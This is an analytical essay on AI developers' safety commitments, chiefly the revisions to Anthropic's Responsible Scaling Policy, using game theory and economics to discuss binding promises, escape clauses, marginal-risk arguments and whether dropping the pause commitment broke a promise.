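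Both sides of the debate have used the story of Ulysses. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an Anthropic board member contrasting the new policy's flexible responses with "tying [ourselves] to the mast".

### Bright lines

Binding commitments usually have a clear trigger, which is valuable in itself. Under Anthropic's old policy, a model reaching a certain capability could have triggered a temporary halt in development. Chris Painter, METR's director, worried that moving away from such binary thresholds could have a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises slowly and no single moment sets off alarms. Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* reports that Painter also found the changes understandable and liked the emphasis on transparent risk reporting.

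Safety standards are likely to slip gradually because companies tend to compare each new model with the last one. If they judged the last model acceptable and the new one is only slightly more dangerous, releasing it looks like a small step, and they can repeat this reasoning many times. A fixed line makes the company compare the new model with a limit it set before it had a model to sell. It also helps employees, officials and journalists who want to object, because they can all notice when a company crosses its own line, even though they will disagree about exactly when a risk has become too great.

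Schelling gives further reasons for clear lines. A union can hold out more convincingly for a wage of $2.00 than for $2.02¼, because a continuous scale has few natural stopping places. If a threat leaves room for judgement, both sides will use that room to avoid an outcome neither of them wants. And nobody can measure whether a country has kept a promise to stimulate exports "as much as possible", a problem shared by OpenAI's promise to "sufficiently minimize" risks.

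But Schelling also gives a reason not to rely on a single threshold. When harm builds up through many steps, he thinks a series of small penalties may be more believable than one large penalty at a critical point. A donor that threatens to end all aid over a misuse of funds may not be taken seriously, but it can credibly threaten to cut a little aid for each misuse. Similarly, someone who wants to stop a person from kicking a dog should threaten a modest punishment for each step towards the dog.

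A developer could follow this advice by attaching a modest, fixed consequence to each rise in capability, such as a few weeks' delay or more computing power for safety work. The developer would be more likely to carry out a small measure than a year-long pause. Staff would also face less of the pressure Karnofsky describes, because no single finding would threaten the company. The response would grow with the danger, which Painter feared would not happen.

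Such a scheme still needs steps that people can observe, and dangerous capabilities are hard to measure. Schelling proposes attaching penalties to visible acts, even somewhat arbitrary ones, as when a law punishes carrying weapons because their use is harder to prevent. Clear rules like this are easier to enforce partly because they ignore details, but those details sometimes matter. Anthropic's original three-month testing interval, for example, was easy to check but, by the company's account, led to rushed tests.

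### A worked example

A simple calculation shows how costly a revision should be. Suppose a company has promised to pause if its tests raise an alarm, and they have just raised one. Pausing would cost the company 10. With probability 0.7, the danger is real and pausing avoids a total harm of 20, including 4 to the company itself. Otherwise, the alarm is false and pausing avoids no harm.

By the time the company has to decide, it knows whether the danger is real. Outsiders do not, so nobody can enforce a promise that applies only to real dangers. The company can revise its promise, but it then incurs a penalty of P. This penalty is a real cost in Schelling's sense, a loss to the company that benefits no one else, so it reduces the total. Going ahead without a penalty counts as 0.

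If the danger is real, pausing costs the company 10 and saves it 4, a net cost of 6. It will revise the promise if P is below 6 and pause if P is above 6. If the alarm is false, pausing costs the full 10, so the company will revise if P is below 10.

A pause is worth 20 − 10 = 10 to everyone together when the danger is real and −10 when the alarm is false. The table shows the results at four values of P.

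| Cost of revising (P) | Danger real (probability 0.7) | Alarm false (probability 0.3) | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Revises: 0 | Revises: 0 | 0 |
| 5 | Revises: −5 | Revises: −5 | −5 |
| 8 | Pauses: 10 | Revises: −8 | 4.6 |
| Prohibitive | Pauses: 10 | Pauses: −10 | 4 |

When there is no penalty for revising the promise, the promise has no effect. When the penalty is prohibitively high, the company always pauses, and the average result is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4. When the penalty, P, is between 6 and 10, the company keeps the promise if pausing is right and drops it if pausing is wrong. At P = 8, the average is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 8 = 4.6. The best penalty is just above 6, where the average approaches 5.2.

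A penalty that is too small is worse than none. At P = 5, the company still revises the promise every time and incurs the penalty, with no benefit. A penalty that is too large still leaves an average of 4. On these numbers, someone who had to guess the right level would therefore do better to guess high.

Even at P = 8, the company loses from this arrangement. Its net loss is 6 when the danger is real and 8 when it is not, or 6.6 on average. Everyone else gains 16 when the danger is real, or 11.2 on average. A purely self-interested company would therefore bind itself only in exchange for something worth more than 6.6, such as trust, recruits or lighter regulation. Others could offer it anything less than 11.2 and still come out ahead. But the company's preferences are time-inconsistent, because it is glad to promise when that wins it these benefits, but once it has them and the alarm sounds,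 it would rather not bear the loss.

#### When the numbers change

Suppose the model has become more valuable, so that pausing costs 16. The company's net cost of pausing is now 12 if the danger is real and 16 if the alarm is false. A penalty of 8 no longer makes the company pause in either case, and the average value is −8. The useful range of penalties is now between 12 and 16, which doesn't overlap with the old range, so no single penalty works properly at both costs.

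If pausing costs 16, the promise may not be worth making. Pausing for a real danger is still worth 20 − 16 = 4, but with a penalty of P = 13 the average is 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 13 = −1.1. The promise matters more, however, if the more valuable model is also more dangerous. Suppose that pausing now avoids harm worth 40, of which the company still bears only 4. A penalty of 13 then gives an average of 0.7 × 24 − 0.3 × 13 = 12.9, while a penalty of 8 still gives −8. A penalty fixed in an early policy could therefore be too small when a pause has become most valuable.

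The useful range of penalties is as wide as the harm the company feels. If it feels none, there is no useful range, because pausing costs it 10 whether or not the danger is real. Any penalty below 10 leads it to drop both promises, and any penalty above 10 leads it to keep both. The penalty can still force a pause, for an average of 4, but it can separate real dangers from false alarms only if the company has its own stake in getting the answer right.

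The company must also know which case it is in, and in Karnofsky's grey zone it does not. There, it would expect pausing to save 0.7 × 4 = 2.8, for a net loss of 7.2. Because that is less than P = 8, it would pause every time, and the average would fall from 4.6 to 4. A binding promise would still help, but allowing exceptions would not.

One might avoid the waste by making P a transfer cost, such as a fine paid to someone else. At P = 8, the fine would cancel out of the total, leaving an average of 7. But the company might persuade the recipient to waive the fine.

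### Costly exceptions and hard floors

Economists have proved more general results about this trade-off. In Susanne Lohmann's *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (1992), a government can make low inflation credible by appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does, but this banker will do too little to help the economy after a severe shock. Lohmann lets the government overrule the banker if it accepts a penalty fixed in advance, and she proves that the best penalty is above zero but finite. The banker then acts independently in ordinary times and gives way in extreme ones just enough to avoid being overruled, so the government never incurs the penalty.

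Her result supports an intermediate penalty, but it depends on assumptions that AI developers may not satisfy. The government must be unable to change the penalty later, and both it and the banker must see how severe the shock is. In her model, the government is also most tempted to intervene when intervention does the most good, but a developer may be most tempted to drop a pause commitment when its model is most valuable, which may also be when the model is most dangerous. In the example, raising the cost of pausing from 10 to 16 created this temptation.

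Manuel Amador, Iván Werning and George-Marios Angeletos derived a different kind of rule in *Commitment vs. Flexibility* (2006). They ask which choices a person should leave open if they want to save but expect to be tempted to spend. The person will later learn how much they really need to spend, but cannot prove it to anyone else. The economists prove that the best arrangement always includes a minimum level of saving. If the probabilities of the various levels of need meet a further condition, that minimum is the only restriction, and the person can freely choose to save any amount above it.

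For a developer, the equivalent would be a minimum set of safeguards it could never remove, with discretion over everything else. This design is attractive because outsiders would not have to judge the company's reasons. But the proof assumes perfect enforcement of the minimum, which a company's own policy cannot provide. *Fiscal Rules and Discretion under Limited Enforcement* (Halac and Yared, 2019) studies the more realistic case of limited enforcement.

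The models show that a commitment can bind at some points and allow exceptions at others, so a developer does not have to choose between flexible and binding commitments. Neither model gives a value for P that a developer should choose.

### Binding oneself to a mistake

In *Ulysses Unbound*, Pelc (2026) asks how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust, the one before the song or the one hearing it. The answer is easy in the story because the song destroys Ulysses' judgement. A company that wants to revise its framework is harder to judge. Money and competition may have worsened its incentives, but it also knows more than it did when it wrote the rule, and an outsider sees only that it has changed its mind.

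Some critics of Anthropic accept that the old policy was a mistake. Habryka thinks the company should stop scaling up its models and campaign for a pause, but he calls the old policy "obviously unworkable" and does not think it would have been a good reason to stop. He argues that a company that paused only because of a badly written promise would look as if it had sabotaged itself and now wanted to hold others back.

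Sánchez-Cuenca discusses a deeper problem, raised by the political scientist Adam Przeworski, which is that governments usually commit themselves after they have come under pressure, and that pressure shapes the commitment. Ulysses, by contrast, ties himself up before he hears the Sirens. In Sánchez-Cuenca's example, a government wants to stop subsidising an unprofitable mine. It can bind itself to refuse the money if it acts early, but if it waits until the miners are in revolt, it may have to bind itself to keep paying.

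AI developers wrote their frameworks while already competing, so they too may have committed to the wrong things. If rules are hard to revise, weak ones will last as long as strong ones. The obvious solution is to penalise loosening and leave companies free to tighten. This works for clear cases, such as a longer testing interval, but less well for mixed changes, such as Anthropic's rewording of its AI research threshold.

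Pressure does not always produce bad commitments, however, because people can learn from past temptation and prepare for the next one. Sánchez-Cuenca describes a king who has learned that he will seize his subjects' money whenever there is a war, so in peacetime he gives up the power to do it. A developer could likewise bind itself between major releases, when no finished model is waiting to be released.

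A company may not want to make commitments that are costly to undo. Sánchez-Cuenca argues that the more credible a commitment is, the less likely anyone is to make it, since the obstacles that prevent repeal also tend to prevent adoption. A company that expects to be held to everything it promises will promise less. Constitutions partly avoid this problem, because a simple majority can often adopt one that only a larger majority can amend. A company could similarly adopt a rule by its usual procedure and require a more demanding procedure to loosen it.

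### Being overtaken

A company may also keep a sound promise and achieve little because its rivals carry on. This was Anthropic's main reason for dropping its pause commitment. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the company's policy states that responsible developers who paused alone "would lose their ability to do safety research". Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, said unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

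In the worked example, pausing for a real danger avoids harm worth 20, or less if a rival would cause some of that harm anyway. Always pausing has an average net benefit of 0.7 times the harm avoided, minus a loss of 10 from the pause, which is positive only if the harm avoided is more than about 14.3. On these numbers, an unbreakable promise to pause stops being worthwhile once rivals would cause about 29% of the harm anyway. The loss from pausing may also exceed 10 if the company permanently loses its place at the frontier.

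This objection to an unconditional promise by a single company is serious, but its strength depends on how much of the danger comes from that company's own models. A developer that lets thieves steal its weights, or loses control of a model on its own computers, can still cause harm however far its rivals have advanced. The objection is strongest when any of several companies could just as easily cause the same danger.

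The objection also treats the rivals' conduct as fixed, although one purpose of a credible promise is to change it. Schelling analyses a game in which both players would be better off if both held back, but each gains by cheating if the other holds back. If the players move in turn, one enforceable promise from the second player is enough, because the first can then safely hold back. If they move at the same time, both need to make enforceable promises. AI developers train their models at the same time, so neither one company binding itself nor all of them making promises they can revise without penalty would solve the problem.

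Schelling suggests that parties who do not yet trust each other should begin with small exchanges. Two people might each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does, but fear that the other will cheat. If they split the money into many small gifts and take turns, neither ever risks more than one instalment. Two developers could similarly test each other with short, verifiable delays before either promised a long one.

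## Clauses that release a company when rivals do not follow

A company that fears being overtaken can promise to stop and specify in advance what its rivals would have to do to release it from that promise. This escape clause falls between an unconditional promise and one the company may revise at will. It is more credible than a general right to amend because the company cannot release itself merely by changing its mind. But the company usually judges for itself whether its rivals have met the condition, so the clause's credibility depends heavily on how strict the condition is and what the company must admit when it uses the clause.

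### How the wording changed

The proposal that launched these policies, METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), already contained such a clause. METR worried that careful developers would slow down while careless ones went ahead as fast as they could. It suggested that in some scenarios a developer might continue development if it believed that the risks from other companies' work were unacceptably high and it had exhausted every other way of preventing them, including intensive lobbying for regulation. The developer would also have to keep working with governments on immediate limits for everyone, including itself.

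Under METR's proposal, a developer using this freedom would have to tell its employees, its board and state authorities that it was invoking the clause and that its scaling was no longer safe. It would also have to describe the catastrophic risks from AI, including its own systems, as immediate. METR thought companies would still prioritize safeguards to avoid openly going ahead with dangerous AI.

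Anthropic had published its first policy a week earlier, with a much narrower clause. It said it could envisage substantially loosening its restrictions in an "extreme emergency". Its example was a clearly bad actor, such as a rogue state, scaling up so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, where AI would help to stop it. An ordinary competitor with weak safeguards would not have qualified. Anthropic said it would act only in consultation with governments and would present its case publicly as far as possible.

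In a footnote to the same policy, Anthropic said it would not count other companies' language models when measuring how much danger its own models added. It wanted to avoid a race to the bottom, and reasoned that a catastrophic risk from its own models would be unacceptable even if other companies' models posed one too.

The wider clause introduced in version 2.0 appears in version 2.2 as a footnote to the rule on amending the policy. Anthropic wrote that it might lower its required safeguards if another frontier developer passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections and so posed a serious risk to the world. Its reason was that the extra risk from its own models would then be small. If it lowered the safeguards, the company would also acknowledge the overall level of risk from AI systems, including its own, and invest significantly in persuading the US government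 to act.

This was less demanding than what METR had proposed. Anthropic did not have to exhaust other remedies first, and it could acknowledge the danger from AI in general without declaring its own scaling unsafe. Anthropic had also planned to consult governments before loosening its rules in an emergency, but now it only had to lobby one government.

OpenAI's 2025 exception has a stricter trigger. OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" that a rival has already developed or released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, so an imminent release is not enough. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support that claim. A rival's lax biology safeguards would not release OpenAI from its rules on cyberattacks. OpenAI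 would have most reason to escape its duty to halt development at Critical, but it is unclear whether it could use the clause to lift that duty.

OpenAI can also take its rivals into account without invoking the clause. When its Safety Advisory Group decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the baseline risk from other companies' models, so a careless rival can make OpenAI's existing safeguards look adequate. OpenAI must publish its reasons for a major release, but it has no adjustment to announce because it hasn't changed its requirements. Anthropic's first policy had ruled out this comparison with other companies' models.

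Google DeepMind took a similar position in February 2025, when it said its adoption of the measures it recommended might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

### The reversed default

In February 2026, Anthropic stopped promising to adopt its most demanding safeguards even if rivals do not, so it no longer needs an escape clause for them. Williams and Freund describe this as a change of baseline, in which the company starts with lower commitments and raises them instead of starting with high ones and reducing them.

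Anthropic's conduct depends on its rivals' conduct in both arrangements, so the two can look equivalent. The table compares them for a model that requires stronger safeguards than Anthropic has.

| What Anthropic knows | Versions 2.0 to 2.2 | Version 3.0 onwards |
|---|---|---|
| Every relevant rival has strong safeguards | Must have strong safeguards | Must match its rivals, delaying if necessary |
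| Anthropic has a clear lead | Must have strong safeguards | Must have strong safeguards, delaying if necessary |
| A rival is going ahead without them | May lower its safeguards | May proceed with its own, weaker plan |
| Too little to tell | Must have strong safeguards | May proceed with its own, weaker plan |

The old and new policies differ most when Anthropic knows too little about its rivals' safeguards, which may be the usual situation. The old policy kept Anthropic's strong safeguards in place in that case, while the new one releases the company from them. Anthropic concedes in the appendix to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that it will often lack the information to determine whether one of its scenarios applies. It can't have strong evidence about every competitor's safeguards if even one developer is secretive.

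Anthropic's two promises to delay apply only to models above the AI research threshold. Anthropic said in November 2026 that it had met that threshold, so whether it has a clear lead now matters in practice.

Anthropic made a milder commitment in the same appendix. If it has strong evidence that a competitor uses a significantly better safeguard that it could adopt at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match that safeguard, though it will not necessarily delay a model to do so. This commitment should be easier to apply, because a company with a good safeguard is usually glad to publicize it.

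Anthropic can still justify going ahead by arguing that its models add little to the danger from other companies' models. If it does this while judging the industry-wide risk to be high, it must compare its models and safeguards with its competitors', explain the benefits of continuing, and report what it has done to alert the public and encourage regulation. When the argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the Risk Report. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* contains the same requirement. The trust therefore has more power over the use of this argument than over amendments to the policy, on which it can only advise.

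### When every developer adds little

Marginal risk is the risk one developer adds, given what the others are already doing. A company can sensibly consider it, since a pause that makes nobody safer has drawbacks and no benefit. But this reasoning becomes a problem when several companies use it at once.

Suppose four developers each have a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon. An attacker needs only one model without safeguards, and if any such model is available, there is a 10% chance each year that an attack succeeds. Once three unguarded models are available, a fourth adds no risk, so each developer can truthfully say that the marginal risk of its own model is zero. All four then release their models without safeguards, and the world faces a 10% annual risk that effective safeguards on all four would have removed.

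The arithmetic is different if the dangers are separate. Suppose each of four developers has an independent 3% chance of losing control of a model on its own computers. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.97⁴, or about 11.5%. If one developer stops, the total falls to 8.7%. If the public would accept no more than 5%, no developer can bring the total below that limit by stopping alone, and each can point this out. Three would have to stop, or all four would have to cut their own risk to about 1.3%. Even so, a developer that stops while the others continue removes 2.7 percentage points of risk, which is hard to call negligible.

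A company that invokes marginal risk should therefore explain which kind of danger it means. It cannot use the argument to show that the total risk is acceptable for either kind. Anthropic is at least required to acknowledge on the record when the total risk is high.

In the biological example, the first developer to release an unguarded model cannot use the argument, because it adds the whole 10%. Anthropic's clause in version 2.2 weakened this check by also covering rivals that were about to cross a threshold, so two developers approaching it together could each have cited the other. OpenAI's clause applies only after a rival has acted. Because OpenAI must remain more protective than the rival it cites, a group of companies with the same clause could not become less protective than the most careless developer.

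One alternative is to set the thresholds for safety levels using a fixed measure of risk, which does not change when a rival releases a model. *Responsible Scaling*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's comparison of company policies with government guidance, suggests this approach. One possible threshold it gives for ASL-4 is a risk of 0.01% a year, measured before safeguards. Fixed thresholds stop each company's standards from falling with its rivals', but they do not limit the total risk from all companies. Four companies that each stay just under a limit create almost four times as much risk as one, so somebody would have to divide an overall limit among them.

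### Who decides that a rival has gone ahead

OpenAI and Anthropic each judge their rivals for themselves, with little evidence. A competitor may keep its most capable models inside the company. Outsiders can try to jailbreak a model after its release, but they cannot see how well the developer protects the weights. The claim that a rival had gone ahead without adequate protection would be easiest to check if the rival had published a dangerous model whose weights anyone can download. In version 2.2, Anthropic noted that it might be difficult or impossible for such a release to pass its safety tests, because users can probably remove the safeguards with further training.

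In less obvious cases, a company that wants to proceed benefits from concluding that its rival has been careless. Williams and Freund also warn that an escape clause gives a company an incentive to argue that its own marginal risk is small even when it isn't. This is one reason they think openly dropping the pause commitment was better than keeping it and later invoking the clause. However, Anthropic can still use marginal risk to justify a decision in a Risk Report, so the incentive remains. The main protection is now the approval of the board and the trust.

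The admission METR proposed would have worked against this incentive. A company that tells its staff and its government that its scaling is no longer safe can expect alarmed customers, resignations and perhaps new regulation, so it would have reason to use the clause only when it had to. But a very damaging admission also gives a company reason to avoid making it, by deciding that its model is just below the threshold, finding its safeguards sufficient, or amending the policy. An escape clause restrains a company only if these alternatives would harm it at least as much.

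Karnofsky would now tone down the proposal's references to unacceptable and immediate danger. In his grey zone, a company could not honestly declare its scaling unsafe, because it would not know whether it was. A clause could still require it to make the weaker statement that it can no longer show its scaling to be safe and is continuing because of what a named competitor has done. That statement would be true but still uncomfortable to publish.

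A company might invoke its escape clause and get no response. Karnofsky expects that in conditions like today's, nobody would be concerned or do anything. Williams and Freund think an actual pause would have been a credible signal of danger and might have prompted collective action. They do not expect the same reaction to a Risk Report that finds the risk unacceptably high and justifies deployment anyway.

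### Handing the lead to others

These clauses are all based on the same belief as version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, that if a developer stops alone, it only gives the lead to someone worse and loses its ability to do safety research.

How much a company would lose by pausing depends on the length of the pause and the size of its lead. A developer that is four months ahead can pause for two months and still be ahead. Anthropic accepts this, since it promises that if it has a clear lead, it will delay until it no longer believes the lead is significant. The argument therefore supports limiting a pause to what the company's lead allows, and is a reason never to pause only for a company with no lead.

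A paused developer also loses only some of its safety research, because it can still study its existing models. In its first policy, Anthropic promised to manage its finances so that it could support a pause, during which its partners would keep access to the models they already had. Over time, the pause would become harder to support as customers moved to better products, and safety research would become harder as the most worrying behaviour appeared only in newer models. A pause of a few months seems manageable, but one of several years probably is not.

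Anthropic has since shown that it can hold back a release without waiting for its rivals. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. But a company gives up less by pausing releases than by pausing training, because its internal research can continue.

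Another weakness is that any developer that thinks itself more careful than its rivals can argue that pausing would hand them the lead. Several developers probably do think this of themselves. If they all refuse to pause for that reason, the public has no simple way to tell which one was right about itself.

Karnofsky also thinks a pause backed by regulation may be more likely if other developers do not expect to win without one, just as the player who is ahead is best placed to offer a draw. This is plausible, but it also gives a company a reason to keep racing for as long as it is winning, and its lead helps bring about a pause only if it eventually offers one.

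### Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by going ahead whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that neither did. Karnofsky strongly denies that AI developers are in this position. He believes some companies not far behind the frontier would see another developer's pause as an opportunity rather than a warning.

That observation does not settle the matter, because a rival in a prisoner's dilemma would also take advantage of a unilateral pause. The answer depends on whether the rival would rather have everyone pause or everyone race. The table ranks the outcomes for a rival in three situations, with 4 as the best.

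| Outcome | Prisoner's dilemma | Rival prefers the race | Rival wants assurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival races, Anthropic pauses | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Both pause | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Both race | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Rival pauses, Anthropic races | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Karnofsky's view makes most sense if some rivals would rather race than join a general pause. A rival might think the danger is exaggerated, or expect a pause to keep it in second place. No promise from Anthropic, however credible, could persuade such a rival to stop. Anthropic's conditional commitments would do no harm, but they would never take effect. The rival would stop only if it changed its mind about the danger or if someone else penalised it for going ahead.

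If the race is a prisoner's dilemma, Schelling's point about enforceable promises applies, and an agreement that binds each company only while the others comply would leave all of them better off. Companies should then work hard to reach one. They would also have reason to worry if a developer announced that it could not commit to pausing alone, since the others might take this to mean that it would defect first.

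Karnofsky replies that Anthropic has not announced that it will proceed whatever the risk. He would not want it to go ahead with high-risk systems if an industry-wide pause looked possible, but he does not want it to have promised to pause regardless. He describes the commitments in the appendix as a signal of intentions and thinks solving a coordination problem would take a different kind of mechanism.

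A rival that wants assurance is the easiest to deal with because it would pause if it could be sure that Anthropic had paused too. Reliable information would be enough, without penalties. Rivals may well differ, and outsiders cannot tell them apart by their public statements, because a company that prefers to race can also say that it would stop if everyone else did.

### Promises that bind only once others join

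Anthropic's promise to match its competitors' safeguards takes effect only when all relevant competitors can already make strong arguments that catastrophic risk is contained. If every developer adopted the same wording, each could wait for the others and none would ever be bound. Developers could avoid this by making their promises take effect at the same time, as many treaties do once enough countries have ratified them. A company would then risk little by signing early, because it would have no obligations until the others had signed too.

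They would have to decide how many developers need to sign. In the example of four developers that might each lose control of a model, the risk falls to 3% if three stop, so an agreement among three would meet the 5% limit. In the biological example, the risk stays at 10% if even one developer doesn't sign. An agreement on misuse may therefore need every capable developer to sign, which gives each of them a veto, while an agreement on internal accidents can do a lot of good even if some don't sign.

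Each member would need to know what the others' most capable models can do, including unreleased ones, whether the promised safeguards work, and whether anyone is secretly training a stronger model. Companies will not willingly show all this to competitors. An outside body could examine each company in confidence and tell the others only whether it was complying. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* makes a related proposal that a responsible third party sign off on high-stakes decisions, including any decision to improve AI capabilities rapidly. This would improve the decisions and assure each developer that the others were behaving responsibly. Anthropic thinks that having third parties oversee all the relevant developers would probably be the best way to carry out its industry-wide recommendations.

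Joining a credible safety regime could save companies some of the cost of defending themselves against one another. Anthropic recommends that developers protect their models against the strongest attackers outside such a regime, and says that members would not need to treat each other as threats to their model weights.

The checks would also have to be quick. If a company is three months ahead and an inspector needs six months to discover that a rival has resumed training, the company may lose its lead before it finds out. With monthly checks, it would risk far less by stopping first.

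## Whether loosening a framework breaks a promise

When Anthropic removed its pause commitment in February 2026, critics said it had broken a promise. The company replied that it had always said the policy would change. Both sides could cite the text, because Anthropic had used the word "commitment" for something it was free to amend.

### Promises, intentions and predictions

Suppose a friend says she will drive you to the airport on Friday. What you can expect from her depends on whether she is promising, stating an intention or making a prediction.

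| What she says | What you may expect | If she doesn't drive you |
|---|---|---|
| "I promise to drive you" | She will do it unless you release her | She owes you an explanation, and perhaps the taxi fare, even if she had a good reason |
| "I'm planning to drive you" | She means it now, and will warn you if she changes her mind | She has done nothing wrong if she warned you in time |
| "I'll probably be free to drive you" | She has given you her honest and reasonably careful judgement | She was mistaken |

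Someone who has only stated an intention may change her mind. Someone who has made a promise needs the other person to release her.

People can also owe something without having promised anything. If your friend plans to give you a lift, and knows that you took her plan as a promise and turned down another lift because of it, she should correct you.

### What Anthropic committed itself to

Anthropic wrote "we commit to pause" in its first policy. It promised to stop scaling up its models, or hold back new ones, whenever it could not keep up with the safety procedures the policy required. It also reserved the right to amend the policy. In the discussion under Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Oliver Habryka argues that this right made the commitment meaningless. He thinks a pause depended mainly on whether Anthropic's leaders still thought it was a good idea, since they could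 change the policy if they did not.

Habryka's argument goes a little too far, because a company that publishes a revisable commitment still promises to obey the rule while it is in force and to change it only by the stated procedure. It is harder to say whether readers could also expect Anthropic to amend its policy only for certain purposes. A landlord who reserves the right to update the house rules may change the laundry hours, but his tenants would rightly object if he used that right to double the rent.

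The first policy gives some support to a limited reading. Anthropic mentioned an "extreme emergency" as the occasion for substantially loosening its restrictions, which suggests that ordinary amendments were meant for other changes. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, Drake Thomas of Anthropic acknowledges that the first version set a higher bar for altering commitments than the company ultimately applied. The escape clause became wider in October 2024, which gave readers less reason for confidence. But in 2026 Anthropic used its general power of amendment instead of that clause, and by its own account the situation it feared had not yet arisen.

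In 2023, Anthropic made something close to a promise with a narrow exception. It widened the exception a year later, and in 2026 it withdrew the promise.

### What staff told outsiders

The best-documented evidence that people took the policy as binding is a written exchange from 2023. A critic complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause, for how long, or what would let it continue. Evan Hubinger, a senior Anthropic employee, replied that "the conditions under which Anthropic commits to pausing in the RSP are very clear" and called such complaints "exceedingly lazy takes". He also pointed to a commitment to decide, by the time the company reached ASL-3, what would halt scaling beyond that level. That commitment closely resembles the promise Anthropic dropped in version 2.1.

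Hubinger says critics have misread the exchange. He was answering a claim that the policy's lines were unclear, and he did not say that Anthropic would never move them. Thomas also thinks the exchange is a poor example, though he expects staff did use the policy to dismiss critics on other occasions. Hubinger's defence fits his words, but the critic had asked when Anthropic "would actually pause", and someone given that answer would reasonably have concluded that the company would pause if the conditions arose.

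According to Mowshowitz, Hubinger also predicted a substantial chance that the commitments would at some point force Anthropic to pause. Habryka set up a prediction market on the question, and by April 2026 the market probability was about 0%. An incorrect prediction isn't a broken promise, but this one suggests that Hubinger sincerely expected the policy to bind.

Habryka's own evidence is stronger in content but harder to check. He had been asking Anthropic employees about an earlier understanding that the company would not advance the frontier of AI capabilities, which he thought it had violated. Many disputed this. In almost every conversation, he says, they contrasted any vague assurances about the frontier with the scaling policy, which they called an explicit commitment that he should hold Anthropic to. Some told him they aimed to withstand state-backed hackers and were ready to pause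 if they could not. By his account, they said the company might revise the policy as it learned more, but not that it would follow the policy only if other companies adopted similar ones.

Habryka is the only source for these conversations, and he is a critic of the company. But he also says that Karnofsky was an exception who had always been clear with him, which someone merely building a case might have left out. Thomas also concedes that many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024 made the commitments sound much more ironclad than they proved to be. Ruben Bloom, another critic, gives a similar account. He says employees told him in 2022 that Anthropic would not push the frontier, and that after the company abandoned that idea, the scaling policy became the reason to trust it.

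There is less evidence about what people did because they believed this. A commenter, aysja, wrote under Karnofsky's post that many people had relied on the promise, including in career decisions. Karnofsky thought such claims probably had some truth, but he was surprised by how few specifics he had seen about who had promised what and who had made important plans because of it. Asking for specifics is fair, though people who regret a career decision may not want to discuss it in public, and current employees have reasons to keep quiet.

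### The charge against Anthropic and the replies

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at the University of Cambridge, asked Anthropic when it had decided that its commitments depended on a favourable environment, and whether it had told all its staff. He wrote that the point of a commitment is that people can rely on it when the environment is unfavourable. He accused Anthropic and its staff of presenting the commitments as firmer than they were, and of using them to dismiss critics, to recruit people concerned about safety, and to argue for voluntary measures at a time when governments were more willing to consider strict regulation. He thought it plausible that the company had also used them to attract investors, but said he could not confirm it.

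Thomas gave the most detailed reply. He said there was no single moment of decision, because no version of the policy clearly explained what a "commitment" was or how to interpret one in a document the company expected to amend. Staff relied on its drafters' intentions and on something like case law. He accepted that the policy had helped with recruitment, though he thought talk of not pushing the frontier had mattered more. He said the company had meant its voluntary commitments to make similar laws more likely by showing that the commitments worked, and he asked how its statements had made regulation less likely. He declined to discuss fundraising, except to note that Anthropic's first major investment round came well before the policy. He said the company, himself included, had shown "pretty poor judgement" in how firm it made the commitments sound.

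With this concession, Thomas accepts much of the charge. He still maintains that Anthropic keeps the commitments in its published policies for as long as those policies stand, and that outsiders were wrong to read them as permanent. But Anthropic's critics could have expected the company to revise its safeguards often and still have been surprised when it gave up the duty to stop.

Karnofsky also says he would never have agreed that the first policies would change only in their details, since he had seen other projects change almost beyond recognition. City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI* similarly quotes a company spokesperson saying that Anthropic had planned from the beginning to "rapidly iterate and improve the policy". In an earlier essay on if-then commitments, Karnofsky had also suggested an escape clause for when a developer without such commitments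 was close to building more capable models. He nevertheless says Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had committed itself to pausing unilaterally.

Readers asked what the point was of commitments that a company could revise at any time. Karnofsky answered that this revision had taken about a year of hard work. One of them, I.M.J. McInnis, was not reassured, because Karnofsky also wanted future revisions to be easier.

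"I don't think we're making any kind of U-turn," Jared Kaplan told Time magazine, explaining that stopping training at Anthropic would not have helped anyone. He may be right if he meant the company's general aims. But Anthropic did reverse its position on the specific duty to stop, even if it had a good reason.

Dario Amodei defended Anthropic in October 2026, after Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI published a list of nine complaints that included the new policy. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei agreed the company could have handled three of the nine matters better but defended the changes to the scaling policy as necessary for flexibility. He also listed nine decisions that he said had made AI safer at a commercial cost. *"I take responsibility"* (Constantin, 2026) describes one of them. Anthropic had its Mythos-class models in February but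 did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger protections against cyberattacks. Amodei thought the delay had probably lost the company much of a several-month lead.

Such a record helps predict what Anthropic will do, but it does not answer Ó hÉigeartaigh, who was asking what the company had led people to expect. A company that often does more than it promised can still break a particular promise.

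### Withdrawing a promise openly

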